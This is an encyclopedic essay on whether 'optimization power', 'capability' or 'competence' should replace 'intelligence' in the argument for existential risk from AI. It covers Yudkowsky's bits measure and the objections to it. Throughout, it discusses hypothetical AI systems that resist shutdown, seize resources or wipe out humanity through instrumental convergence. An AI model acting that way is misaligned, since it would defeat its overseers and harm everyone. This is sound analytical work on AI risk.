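# Optimization power, capability and competence in place of "intelligence" in the argument for AI risk

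## The risk argument and the trouble with the word "intelligence"

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (cited in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) described machines that design better machines. He left open whether this would lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

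In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

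Most of the later argument concerns that proviso. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. A longer version separates the claim that people can build such a system from the claim that they could not control it, and spells out why odd goals would be dangerous:

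1. Feasibility: people can build AI systems far more intelligent than any human.
2. Control: people would find it hard to control a system far more intelligent than they are.
3. Goals: the final goals of such a system, the things it pursues for their own sake, could be almost anything.
4. Conflict: with enough intelligence behind them, most final goals conflict with human survival.

If all four premises hold, anyone who builds such a system puts human survival at risk. Good's intelligence explosion is an argument that such a system is feasible. The premises about goals and conflict rest on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended.

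The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system could care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, not how likely engineers are to build any particular system, though Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple, inhuman goal is probably easier to make than one with human values.

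The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means serve so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi could use unlimited matter and energy, and has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. *Why We Need Friendly AI* adds that such a machine would correctly see that people do not want it to take their resources, and would therefore count them as a threat. The thesis has limits that the bare premise about conflict leaves out. Bostrom notes that an agent without easy ways to gather resources, or one that faces rivals of similar strength, may find expansion not worthwhile.

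### Rival definitions and flattering associations

The word "intelligence", or a related word, appears in three of the four premises, and people do not agree on what it means. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked experts to define it and received 14 answers. Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. Sternberg and Kaufman report in *Human Abilities* that experts at a similar symposium 65 years later still stressed learning and adaptation but gave new weight to metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself.

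AI researchers mostly mean something else by "intelligence". In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than 70 definitions into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bostrom similarly defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to goals that someone or something else has set.

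The choice of definition changes how plausible the premises look. On Terman's definition, the premise about control is weak, because a system can be superb at abstract thought and have no means of resisting anyone. If intelligence includes self-understanding and self-control, the premise about goals seems odd, since we might expect a machine with a great deal of both to notice that it was devoting its existence to sand. On Bostrom's definition, the premise about goals is easy to accept. To show how little his definition demands, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way but is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that such a man could still plan impeccably and so count as highly intelligent.

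Readers who have never seen any of these definitions bring their own. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that this makes "intelligence" a poor word for discussing powerful machines. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, they cite several decades of psychology on what ordinary people think intelligence is. Laypeople associate it with being creative, self-confident, socially competent and careful, and see it as opposed to dishonesty, apathy and unreliability. These associations vary between cultures. Chinese respondents tended to stress modesty and perseverance along with memory and analysis, while studies in Africa found more emphasis on social skill.

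Much of this evidence comes from the Yale psychologist Robert Sternberg. For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), researchers asked people in a college library, outside a supermarket and in a railroad station to list behaviors typical of intelligence and of its absence. Experts and laypeople then rated the behaviors, and the two groups largely agreed. The laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters. Two were predictable, practical problem solving and verbal ability. The third was social competence, which included accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes.

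A later study by Sternberg (1985), *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, bears more directly on the risk argument. Thirty adults from New Haven rated 156 behaviors on a nine-point scale for how typical each was of an ideally intelligent, an ideally creative and an ideally wise person. Across the behaviors, the ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.33 for intelligence and creativity. Among professors in four fields, who rated behaviors from their own fields, the correlation between intelligence and wisdom ranged from 0.42 in philosophy to 0.78 in art. The philosophers were the only group to place intelligence nearer to creativity than to wisdom.

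These numbers support Muehlhauser and Helm only in part. Sternberg asked people to describe an *ideally* intelligent person, which encourages flattering descriptions, and nobody in the study was thinking about machines. The behaviors on both of Sternberg's lists, for intelligence and for wisdom, also mostly concern reasoning, such as having a logical mind. "Is fair" and "displays concern for others" appear only under wisdom. So the study gives good evidence that people conflate intelligence with good judgment, but much weaker evidence that they expect intelligent people to be kind.

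Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the affect heuristic, in which people draw conclusions by consulting their feelings, could also explain why people expect intelligence to come with kindness. People feel warmly about intelligence, so they credit those who have more of it with more of every other good trait.

Associating intelligence with IQ adds a further complication, because it can lead people to apply facts about human test-takers to machines. "Has a high IQ level" was one of the behaviors on Sternberg's list, and people whose descriptions of themselves came close to the ideal of an intelligent person also tended to score higher on a standard test (a correlation of 0.48 in a sample of 30). In 2007, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, and cited as partial evidence that criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that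 the causes of this pattern lie in human brains and societies, which have little to do with machine intelligence. This is a sound objection to Hall's evidence, but it gives no reason to expect machines to behave badly.

Some associations of the word "intelligence" make the machine seem weaker than the argument requires. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies to people who point out that nerds do not run the world. It accepts this, but the book uses "intelligence" to mean "the property that separates humans from mice", which includes a politician's charisma and a soldier's aim as much as skill at chess. Readers will doubt the premise about control if they think of book learning, or the premise about goals if they think of wisdom.

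### The premises in other words

A familiar form of that second doubt is that a truly intelligent machine would see that a goal such as covering the world in paperclips was foolish and give it up. Müller and Cannon give a philosophical version of the objection, in which a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. They use it to charge that the risk argument equivocates between two meanings of "intelligence".

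One response is to stop using the word, as Muehlhauser and Helm did when they replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". Bostrom kept "intelligence" but offered "optimization process" in passing as a more neutral name for a thinking system. An optimization process is anything that reliably pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whether or not it thinks. Its optimization power is, roughly, how small a target it can hit among all possible outcomes. Other writers prefer "capability", meaning what a system can do on a stated class of tasks, regardless of its inner workings or goals. "Competence", common in popular writing, is success at achieving whatever objective a system has.

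Side by side, the premises look like this:

| | "Intelligence" | "Optimization power" | "Capability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build AI systems far more intelligent than any human. | People can build processes with far more optimization power than any human. | People can build AI systems that far outdo any human at nearly every task that matters for getting one's way. |
| Control | People would find it hard to control a system far more intelligent than they are. | People would find it hard to keep such a process from the outcomes it pushes toward. | People would find it hard to control a system that outdoes them at those tasks. |
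| Goals | The final goals of such a system could be almost anything. | Such a process could push toward the top of almost any ordering of outcomes. | The final goals of such a system, if it has any, could be almost anything. |
| Conflict | With enough intelligence behind them, most final goals conflict with human survival. | In most orderings, the outcomes at the top have no living humans in them. | With enough capability behind them, most final goals conflict with human survival. |

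Using "optimization power" instead changes every premise. The premise about goals becomes nearly true by definition, because one can only measure optimization against some ordering of outcomes, and the definition doesn't specify which one. People also don't expect an optimization process to find its ordering foolish. The premise about control becomes easier to grant, since a process that reliably hits a small target even while people try to deflect it is by definition hard to stop. The argument then depends mostly on feasibility, because someone has to show that people can build such a process. The premise about conflict becomes a claim about the outcome the process reaches, and instrumental convergence becomes the explanation of how it gets there.

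Replacing "intelligence" with "capability" changes the argument less. The premise about feasibility needs a list of which tasks count, which makes it longer but also testable. The premise about goals now applies only if the system has goals. Knowing what a system can do doesn't tell us what it wants, or whether it wants anything, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that capable systems have goals.

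Yudkowsky and Soares keep the word "intelligence" but define it by the work it does, which is predicting and steering the world. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster wheel share almost no parts, but both count as engines because of the work they do. Good predictors with the same information converge, because their predictions are checked against the same reality. Good steerers may still pursue different ends, as when two skilled generals fight on opposite sides. This is the orthogonality thesis again, since skill at steering leaves the destination open. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "words are just words" and don't object to other definitions of intelligence in other contexts.

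The new wording leaves three factual questions open. The first is whether ability is general. Müller and Cannon point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero is already superhuman at finding means to its goal, yet threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to remain superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in which case "far outdoes any human" may never be true in every domain.

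Another question is whether capable systems act coherently, meaning that their actions fit one stable set of goals. The supplement appeals to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had beliefs and a consistent scale of values. The theorem does not establish how wasteful a real and very capable system might be.

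The risk argument also depends on a step from ability to power over the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate, and that inventive brilliance is a poor guide to who will have it. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper. An AI system could be more inventive than any human, but whether it gained power would depend on what it could do with its inventions and who would work with it.

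## Why some theorists speak of optimization power

Among the terms that theorists use in place of "intelligence", "optimization power" has the most developed theory. Most of that theory comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He prefers the term to "intelligence" because a machine that harms people on a large scale does so by steering the world toward outcomes that are bad for them, and a machine that can do that is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

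### A concept wider than mind

Yudkowsky was already looking for a concept broader than intelligence in 2002. Another contributor to SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, had suggested not using the word "intelligence" in discussions of evolution, because the two differ so much. In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied with a notion that would cover both, which he called "nonaccidental" achievement, meaning that a physical process develops toward some goal by more than luck.

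The phrase "really powerful optimization process" followed two years later. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a safe AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He began with a "misleading terminology alert", writing that he still called the machine an AI or a superintelligence, but that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. "Friendly" was his term for an AI that is safe and benevolent. He also wrote that such a process "is not a god". One of his examples of failure is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The machine need not be malicious or stupid to do this, because its training happened to rank tiny smiley faces highest.

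Other people also used the phrase. A critic of the essay shortened it to "RPOP" in *SIAI CV critique*. On the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, *Really powerful optimization process* recommends the phrase in some contexts because "artificial intelligence" can suggest something humanlike. A machine that was neither humanlike nor sentient could still change the future drastically and precisely.

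Natural selection is the main reason for speaking of a "process" rather than a mind. In *Optimization*, a blog post from September 2008, Yudkowsky agrees with creationists that shaking a box of atoms would not produce a rabbit, but points out that natural selection differs from shaking because it retains the chance mutations that help an organism reproduce. Over a few billion years, these accumulate into a rabbit without anyone planning it. Nor does nature as a whole have one purpose, as Yudkowsky explains in *An Alien God*, since there are as many separate "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Selection makes genes for catching rabbits more common among foxes and genes for evading foxes more common among rabbits. Extremely improbable and well-fitted designs can therefore come from something that has no thoughts, and a theory of powerful processes that covered only minds would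 leave out the process that produced every mind so far.

In reply to a comment on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gave a second reason for speaking of optimization. He said that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one engineer or crew of engineers, and that no single "optimizer" deserves all the credit.

*My Naturalistic Awakening*, another post from September 2008, describes how he arrived at the general idea. In 2002 he still thought of evolution and intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that guarantees a certain outcome. If the outcome is bound to happen, so is whatever leads to it, and whatever leads to that. Such an effect neither thinks nor evolves, but it narrows down what can happen, just as an engineer or natural selection does. With three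 cases to compare instead of two, he saw that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

Many AI researchers had already defined intelligence as achieving goals. Yudkowsky treats optimization power as a different idea because he thinks "goal" is still a word about minds. People who hear it imagine an agent that wants something, and then naturally ask whether the agent might think better of its goal or realize that its programmers meant something else. Those questions make no sense for the device in the story. Yudkowsky reports that this view changed his mind about his own work. He saw that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into all-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

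This explains why Yudkowsky found the concept persuasive, but the device could mislead readers about AI. It can't reconsider its goal because it can't reflect, whereas engineers might well build a machine that can. The example does show that something can steer events effectively without the ability to reflect, so anyone who expects a powerful machine to revise a foolish goal needs a reason beyond its power. A commenter also objected that his own mind did not work like an optimization process. Yudkowsky replied that not all minds are good optimizers and that humans in particular "are hacks".

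### Measuring a target in bits

Yudkowsky uses a car to explain his measure of optimization power. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10^29 atoms, and almost every other way of arranging them would not produce a vehicle. Most arrangements that do run would be worse for the driver. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always break it. A very small share of arrangements would be faster or safer than the Corolla, so the car is not optimal. But it is heavily optimized, because its designers had to find one of the very few arrangements that are at least that good.

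*Optimization* and its sequel, *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), turn this into a number in four steps:

1. Take a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from better to worse by the standard of the process in question.
2. Take a base measure, which gives each outcome a weight according to how likely it would be without any optimization. In the simplest case every outcome has the same weight.
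3. Look at the outcome that the process actually reached. Add up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total weight of all outcomes.
4. Turn that share upside down and take its logarithm to base two. The result is the optimization power in bits.

As a formula:

optimization power = log2(total weight ÷ weight of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose that a process chooses one of 1,000,000 possible designs, all equally weighted, and that its choice is the eighth best. Eight designs are then at least as good, counting the chosen one. Their share is 8 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 125,000, and log2(125,000) is about 16.9 bits. Somebody choosing designs at random would need 125,000 attempts on average to do as well. Here is how other results from the same million designs would score:

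| Rank of the chosen design | Share at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000th (worst) | all of them | 0 bits |
| 500,000th | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 8th | 1 in 125,000 | 16.9 bits |
| 4th | 1 in 250,000 | 17.9 bits |
| 1st | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

Each additional bit means the target is half as large. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since real achievements are far more improbable than anything in the table. Randomly reordering the letters of a book would take vastly more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

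The score also measures how surprising the outcome would be without optimization, so a high score is good evidence that some optimization process produced the outcome. It doesn't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If nobody knows which way the switch is set, forcing it into the right position takes only one bit of optimization.

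To use the measure, an observer has to know what the process prefers. Yudkowsky treats this as a guess to be tested. The observer uses part of the evidence to infer what the process is steering toward and how strongly, then checks whether the result predicts anything new. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, passes this test easily. Hardly anyone can predict its moves, but it is easy to predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Deep Blue has won. In a billiard shot, by contrast, the only way to predict where the balls will stop is to follow them all the way there. And if a coin always lands heads, saying that it prefers heads predicts nothing more. Yudkowsky also accepts that some systems have no consistent ranking. In evolution, one version of a gene can beat another, which beats a third, which beats the first,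 and while a population cycles through these versions nothing is being optimized.

Exact scores are hard to calculate, and he did not expect anyone to do so outside small, formal problems. He compared the measure to ideal rules of probability, which nobody can follow exactly but which still define what people are trying to approximate.

### Why bits are not yet intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he did not think a high score was enough to make something intelligent. When the economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments how intelligence differed from wealth and power, which also bring about unlikely results, Yudkowsky answered that he did not "directly equate" intelligence with raw bits in some arbitrary domain.

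Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. This is why he can call evolution "stupid by human standards" while admitting that human engineers can't yet build a butterfly. Evolution needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time, and engineers get their results with a tiny fraction of either. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that without such a correction, the "best" method for most problems is to try every possibility.

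The correction can be large, as the example of the million designs shows. Someone who tests all of them is certain to find the best and scores 19.9 bits. An engineer who tests 100 promising ones and settles on the eighth best scores only 16.9, but gains more than 8,000 times as many bits per test. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky's post of October 28, 2008, also allows for another method, which is to count the optimization that went into building the system. Deep Blue's programmers did a great deal of work before the machine played its first game, so they deserve part of the credit for its victories.

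The term "cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, which optimized very well in chess but could do nothing else. Animals are often narrow in a similar way. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but a person can watch both and learn to build either. Yudkowsky also counts natural selection as cross-domain, since it has solved problems as different as flight and digestion, though it is not efficient.

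Parts of this definition are older. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky reviewed Legg's collection of definitions and dismissed those from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts", but he preferred some of the 18 from AI researchers. One, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, involved making the best use of limited resources, including time. Another, by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, was the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities, which already contains the idea of a small target. In a 2012 chapter, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's version almost unchanged, defining intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to its preferences. In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser again proposed optimization power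 divided by resources used, and defended it as an imprecise but useful working definition.

For the risk argument, total optimization power matters more than optimization power per unit of resources. An inefficient machine with a huge supply of computers and money could do as much damage as an efficient one with less. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum discussion, wrote that people probably care more about optimization power than about intelligence. On some days, the participant preferred to speak of an "optimization power explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Efficiency still affects how soon such a machine could exist, because an efficient design can do more with the resources its builders already have.

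Bostrom uses the same phrase for something else, and he too divides it by something. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he models how quickly a machine might improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, defines optimization power as the effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. If recalcitrance stays the same and the system supplies most of the effort, and supplies more as it gets smarter, its intelligence grows exponentially. A participant in the reading group thought the chapter made a weak case for a fast rise, because its reasons for expecting low recalcitrance mostly describe one-off gains, so the argument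 needs the effort to grow by a huge amount.

Yudkowsky's quantity measures how small a target a process has hit, while Bostrom's measures the work put into a project, even if that work achieves very little. A thousand engineers who spent a year failing to improve an AI system would have applied a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense without changing the system's own power to steer the world.

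### The superoptimizer and the genie

Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to avoid the flattering associations of "intelligence", and they use "optimization power" a little differently from Yudkowsky. They mean how well a system can be expected to do across many goals, rather than how small a target it hit on one occasion. They took the informal idea from Legg but thought his mathematics covered too little, because it deals only with agents that seek a reward signal. They wanted to include machines whose goals concern the state of the world itself.

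A machine with an extreme amount of this power is a "machine superoptimizer". They argue that several comforting conclusions no longer follow once the machine is described this way. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its optimization power doesn't imply that it will be honest, or modest enough to decide at some point that there are enough paperclips and look for a different aim. Moral arguments might have no effect on it. It might not even be conscious, or understand anything in the sense the philosopher John Searle meant when he argued that a computer can process symbols without knowing what they mean.

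These points are correct, but they concern what the definition leaves out. Power over paperclip production doesn't rule out honesty either, and designers may be able to build an honest superoptimizer. Using the term "optimization power" removes a bad reason for expecting good character, but to predict how a particular machine will behave, one would still have to know how its builders made it.

Muehlhauser and Helm tell a story about a "Golem Genie" to show what a superoptimizer might do with a goal that sounds good. The name comes from the creature in Jewish folklore that in some tales does exactly as told, with unfortunate results. In the story, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone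 states.

The obvious candidate goals all go wrong. If the genie is told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience in an endless loop. A machine told to minimize human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires would find that those desires conflict, and it might find it easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

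Muehlhauser and Helm trace these results to two properties of the genie that they argue a superoptimizer would share. One is superpower, the ability to reshape reality in ways that people do not expect. The other is literalness, the habit of following precise rules and ignoring common sense. The word "superoptimizer" implies only superpower, so they argue for literalness separately. Common sense, they say, consists of psychological traits that evolved in humans, so an artificial mind need not have them. This is reasonable, but it shows only that an artificial mind could lack common sense, which is a good deal weaker than showing that it would.

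In 2013 the legal scholar John Danaher restated the story as an explicit argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The first premise is that if something is vastly more powerful than people, and its goals conflict with theirs, doom is likely to follow. The second is that any superintelligent machine people build is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are, and the third is that its goals are likely to conflict with theirs. Danaher regards the first premise as relatively uncontroversial, and it doesn't mention intelligence. The second does, and he notes that some people dispute it because they think engineers could keep a superintelligent machine in a "box" from which it couldn't act on the world. Someone who says "superoptimizer" from the start can easily miss that the second premise needs an argument.

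### Steering without the label

Yudkowsky makes the case best in *Optimization*. If an AI hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and clears the solar system of human life, he writes, "you are still dead", even if a skeptic had called the AI mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent". Conversely, an AI with very little ability to steer the future can't do much harm or good, however brilliantly it converses. Yudkowsky concludes that the concept of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale.

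If the harm depends on where the world ends up, and the machine determines that, then it makes no difference whether the machine's ability counts as "intelligence". A machine's lack of consciousness, understanding or some other ingredient of true intelligence is therefore reassuring only if the machine would need that ingredient to determine where the world ends up. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, a 2012 forum post, describes speaking of optimization processes as a way to "taboo" the disputed word, which means agreeing not to use it and saying what one meant by it instead.

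A more recent forum post, *Optimization & AI Risk*, applies the idea to people as well as machines. The optimizer may be an AI pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or a small group using AI to stage a coup. In both cases, everyone else has to live in a world pushed hard toward an ordering they do not share, and according to the post they are unlikely to enjoy it. Whether they do depends on how far the orderings differ, since most people would benefit if a laboratory pushed very hard toward a cure for malaria. A commenter mentioned Goodhart's law as a reason to worry even when the goal is a good one. If the stated target is not quite what one wanted, optimizing harder for it tends to make side effects more likely and worse.

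Defining intelligence as optimization power works less well against an objection about facts. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later studied the brain, predicted that machines would never set off an intelligence explosion, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training a machine in each area of expertise takes time. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) replies that intelligence, if defined as optimization power, does not necessarily need experience or learning. The definition does leave them out, but a machine that is supposed to steer an economy or win a war still has to acquire knowledge of economies and wars, and Hawkins's objection was about how long that takes.

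## Whether optimization power can be measured

Unlike "intelligence", "optimization power" has a formula. Someone has to supply a base measure and a preference ordering, and the result depends heavily on both. Most technical objections to the term are about where these inputs come from, and others are about whether the result tracks anything dangerous.

### The default that a score assumes

The process that chose the eighth best of a million designs scored 16.9 bits because every design had the same weight. But suppose the designs are for a bridge, and skilled local builders would have had an even chance of picking one of the best eight without any help. If the base measure reflects this, outcomes at least as good as the one reached have half the total weight, and the process scores log2(2), or 1 bit, for choosing the same design.

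*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post from May 2023, favors weighting outcomes by how likely they were by default. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a default probability of one in four. This makes the score easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose the default. It could be random legal moves for a chess program, but it is much harder to choose for an AI system that runs a large company, because the company's rivals and customers would also have behaved differently without the system.

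One commenter on the post noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person wanting a taco could show very different amounts of optimization power in the two places. The commenter thought that finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. Another objected that the more an observer knows about a machine, the less its results surprise them, so an observer who knew everything would never find an optimizer. A third replied that the surprise should be that of someone who believes no optimizer is present. This answers the second objection, because an observer who knows all about a machine can still ask how likely its results would have been without it. It doesn't solve the taco problem, because the observer still has to define what "without it" means.

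The choice of base measure matters less for the most extreme outcomes, because any sensible one gives almost no weight to a solar system full of tiny smiley faces. The choice matters much more for the steps that might lead there, such as an AI system gaining control of a company, because companies often change hands.

### Inferring what a process prefers

An observer who sees only behavior can always invent a preference ordering that puts whatever happened at the top. *Defining optimization*, an online article, compares this to the argument that any series of choices maximizes some utility function, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are. The article says a good definition should deal with this problem, but doesn't treat it as a serious threat to the concept of optimization.

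Yudkowsky's answer in *Measuring Optimization Power* relies on the principle of minimum message length, which favors the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the evidence, including the explanation itself. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string, which takes 30 bits to write down. An observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly this string, but stating that goal would take the same 30 bits, plus a few more to introduce the mind. The claim makes the message longer, so the observer should drop it. But "This program tries to win at chess" takes only one sentence and shortens the description of every game the program plays.

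Yudkowsky adds that there should be no better description available that leaves out optimization. He accepts that this makes the test depend on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

The predictions in this test are not subjective, though the test itself may seem too subjective for an argument about what machines will do to people. If an observer correctly predicts that a program will win, it wins, even if someone with more time could have calculated every move. In practice, the test also needs a good deal of behavior, because a system that has acted only once gives an observer little to compress.

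### Evidence and difficulty

A high score is usually good evidence of an optimization process, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found an exception. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that there is no optimizer, even though luck alone would do at least that well only once in 1,024 tries. Judging the evidence requires comparing how likely that exact result is with and without an optimizer, but the score is based on the combined probability of that result and every better one. The commenter compared this to the fallacy behind p-values.

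The commenter acknowledged that the problem goes away if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. Otherwise the objection is correct, and the score alone can't establish that an optimizer was involved. The score can still measure how small a target something hit. But anyone who gets a modest result from testing an AI system needs some idea of how a strong optimizer would have behaved on the same test.

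Another objection is that a small target may be easy to hit. One commenter compared a landscape with a single hill to an equally large landscape with many. Always walking upward leads to the top of the single hill but can end on a minor peak in the other landscape, yet reaching the highest point scores the same in both. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* similarly compared subtraction with the famously hard problem of finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator scores as highly on subtraction as a revolutionary machine does on the logic problem.

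Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching. Researchers had recently written a program that provably plays checkers perfectly from the starting position. If easy, mechanical solutions didn't count, he argued, playing checkers would now require no optimization power, because the program is as deterministic as water running downhill. He thought this absurd, and noted that chess might look just as trivial to a more advanced mind. The critics wanted to measure how impressive a solution is to humans, which he considered a more complicated idea that one should build on top of optimization power.

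This is a good defense of counting the checkers program, but it doesn't rule out counting water too. Water reliably ends up in low places, which are a small target if the base measure spreads its possible positions evenly over a landscape. Yudkowsky can exclude water with the message-length test, since a short law of physics describes its behavior without mentioning preferences. So he needs both the test and the score. The defense also doesn't make the calculator comparable to the revolutionary machine. We can infer little from a machine's score on one problem about what it can do on others, which is why Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes the term "cross-domain".

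The 2012 discussion began with the worry that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, so an AI that found it would be nothing to fear. Commenters answered that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault in the measure. If half of all available plans have at least a 99% chance of success, one bit of optimization is enough to find one of them, and another hundred bits can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point. Their answer seems right, but it is another reason not to judge how dangerous an AI is by bits alone.

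### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Engineers often train a neural network by searching for one that earns a high reward. The network they find might itself search for actions that score well on a different standard that matched the reward only during training. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) wanted a better definition of optimization so that this could be detected from the program's code before anyone ran it.

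The definitions he criticizes count a system as optimizing some quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap passes this test because without it, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill. Yet the cap is only a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

Filan concedes that this example does not refute Yudkowsky's definition, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "optimizer". His other example is his own liver, which is hard to describe simply. If it stopped working, he would die and earn no more money, and almost nothing else it could do would make him much richer. By the definitions he criticizes, the liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance. He thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver removes toxins and makes proteins, even if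 that description predicts its behavior less precisely.

Commenters suggested several repairs. One was to say that caps and livers are products of optimizers, namely engineers and natural selection. Filan agreed that this was important, but said the proposed wording would also make natural selection the product of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. It would stay on even when people worked hard to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. The example suggests that optimizers differ from ordinary caps in how many kinds of interference they can overcome.

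In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the reverse case, an optimizer that fails the test. He is playing Go and choosing his moves carefully to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is obviously not trying to lose.

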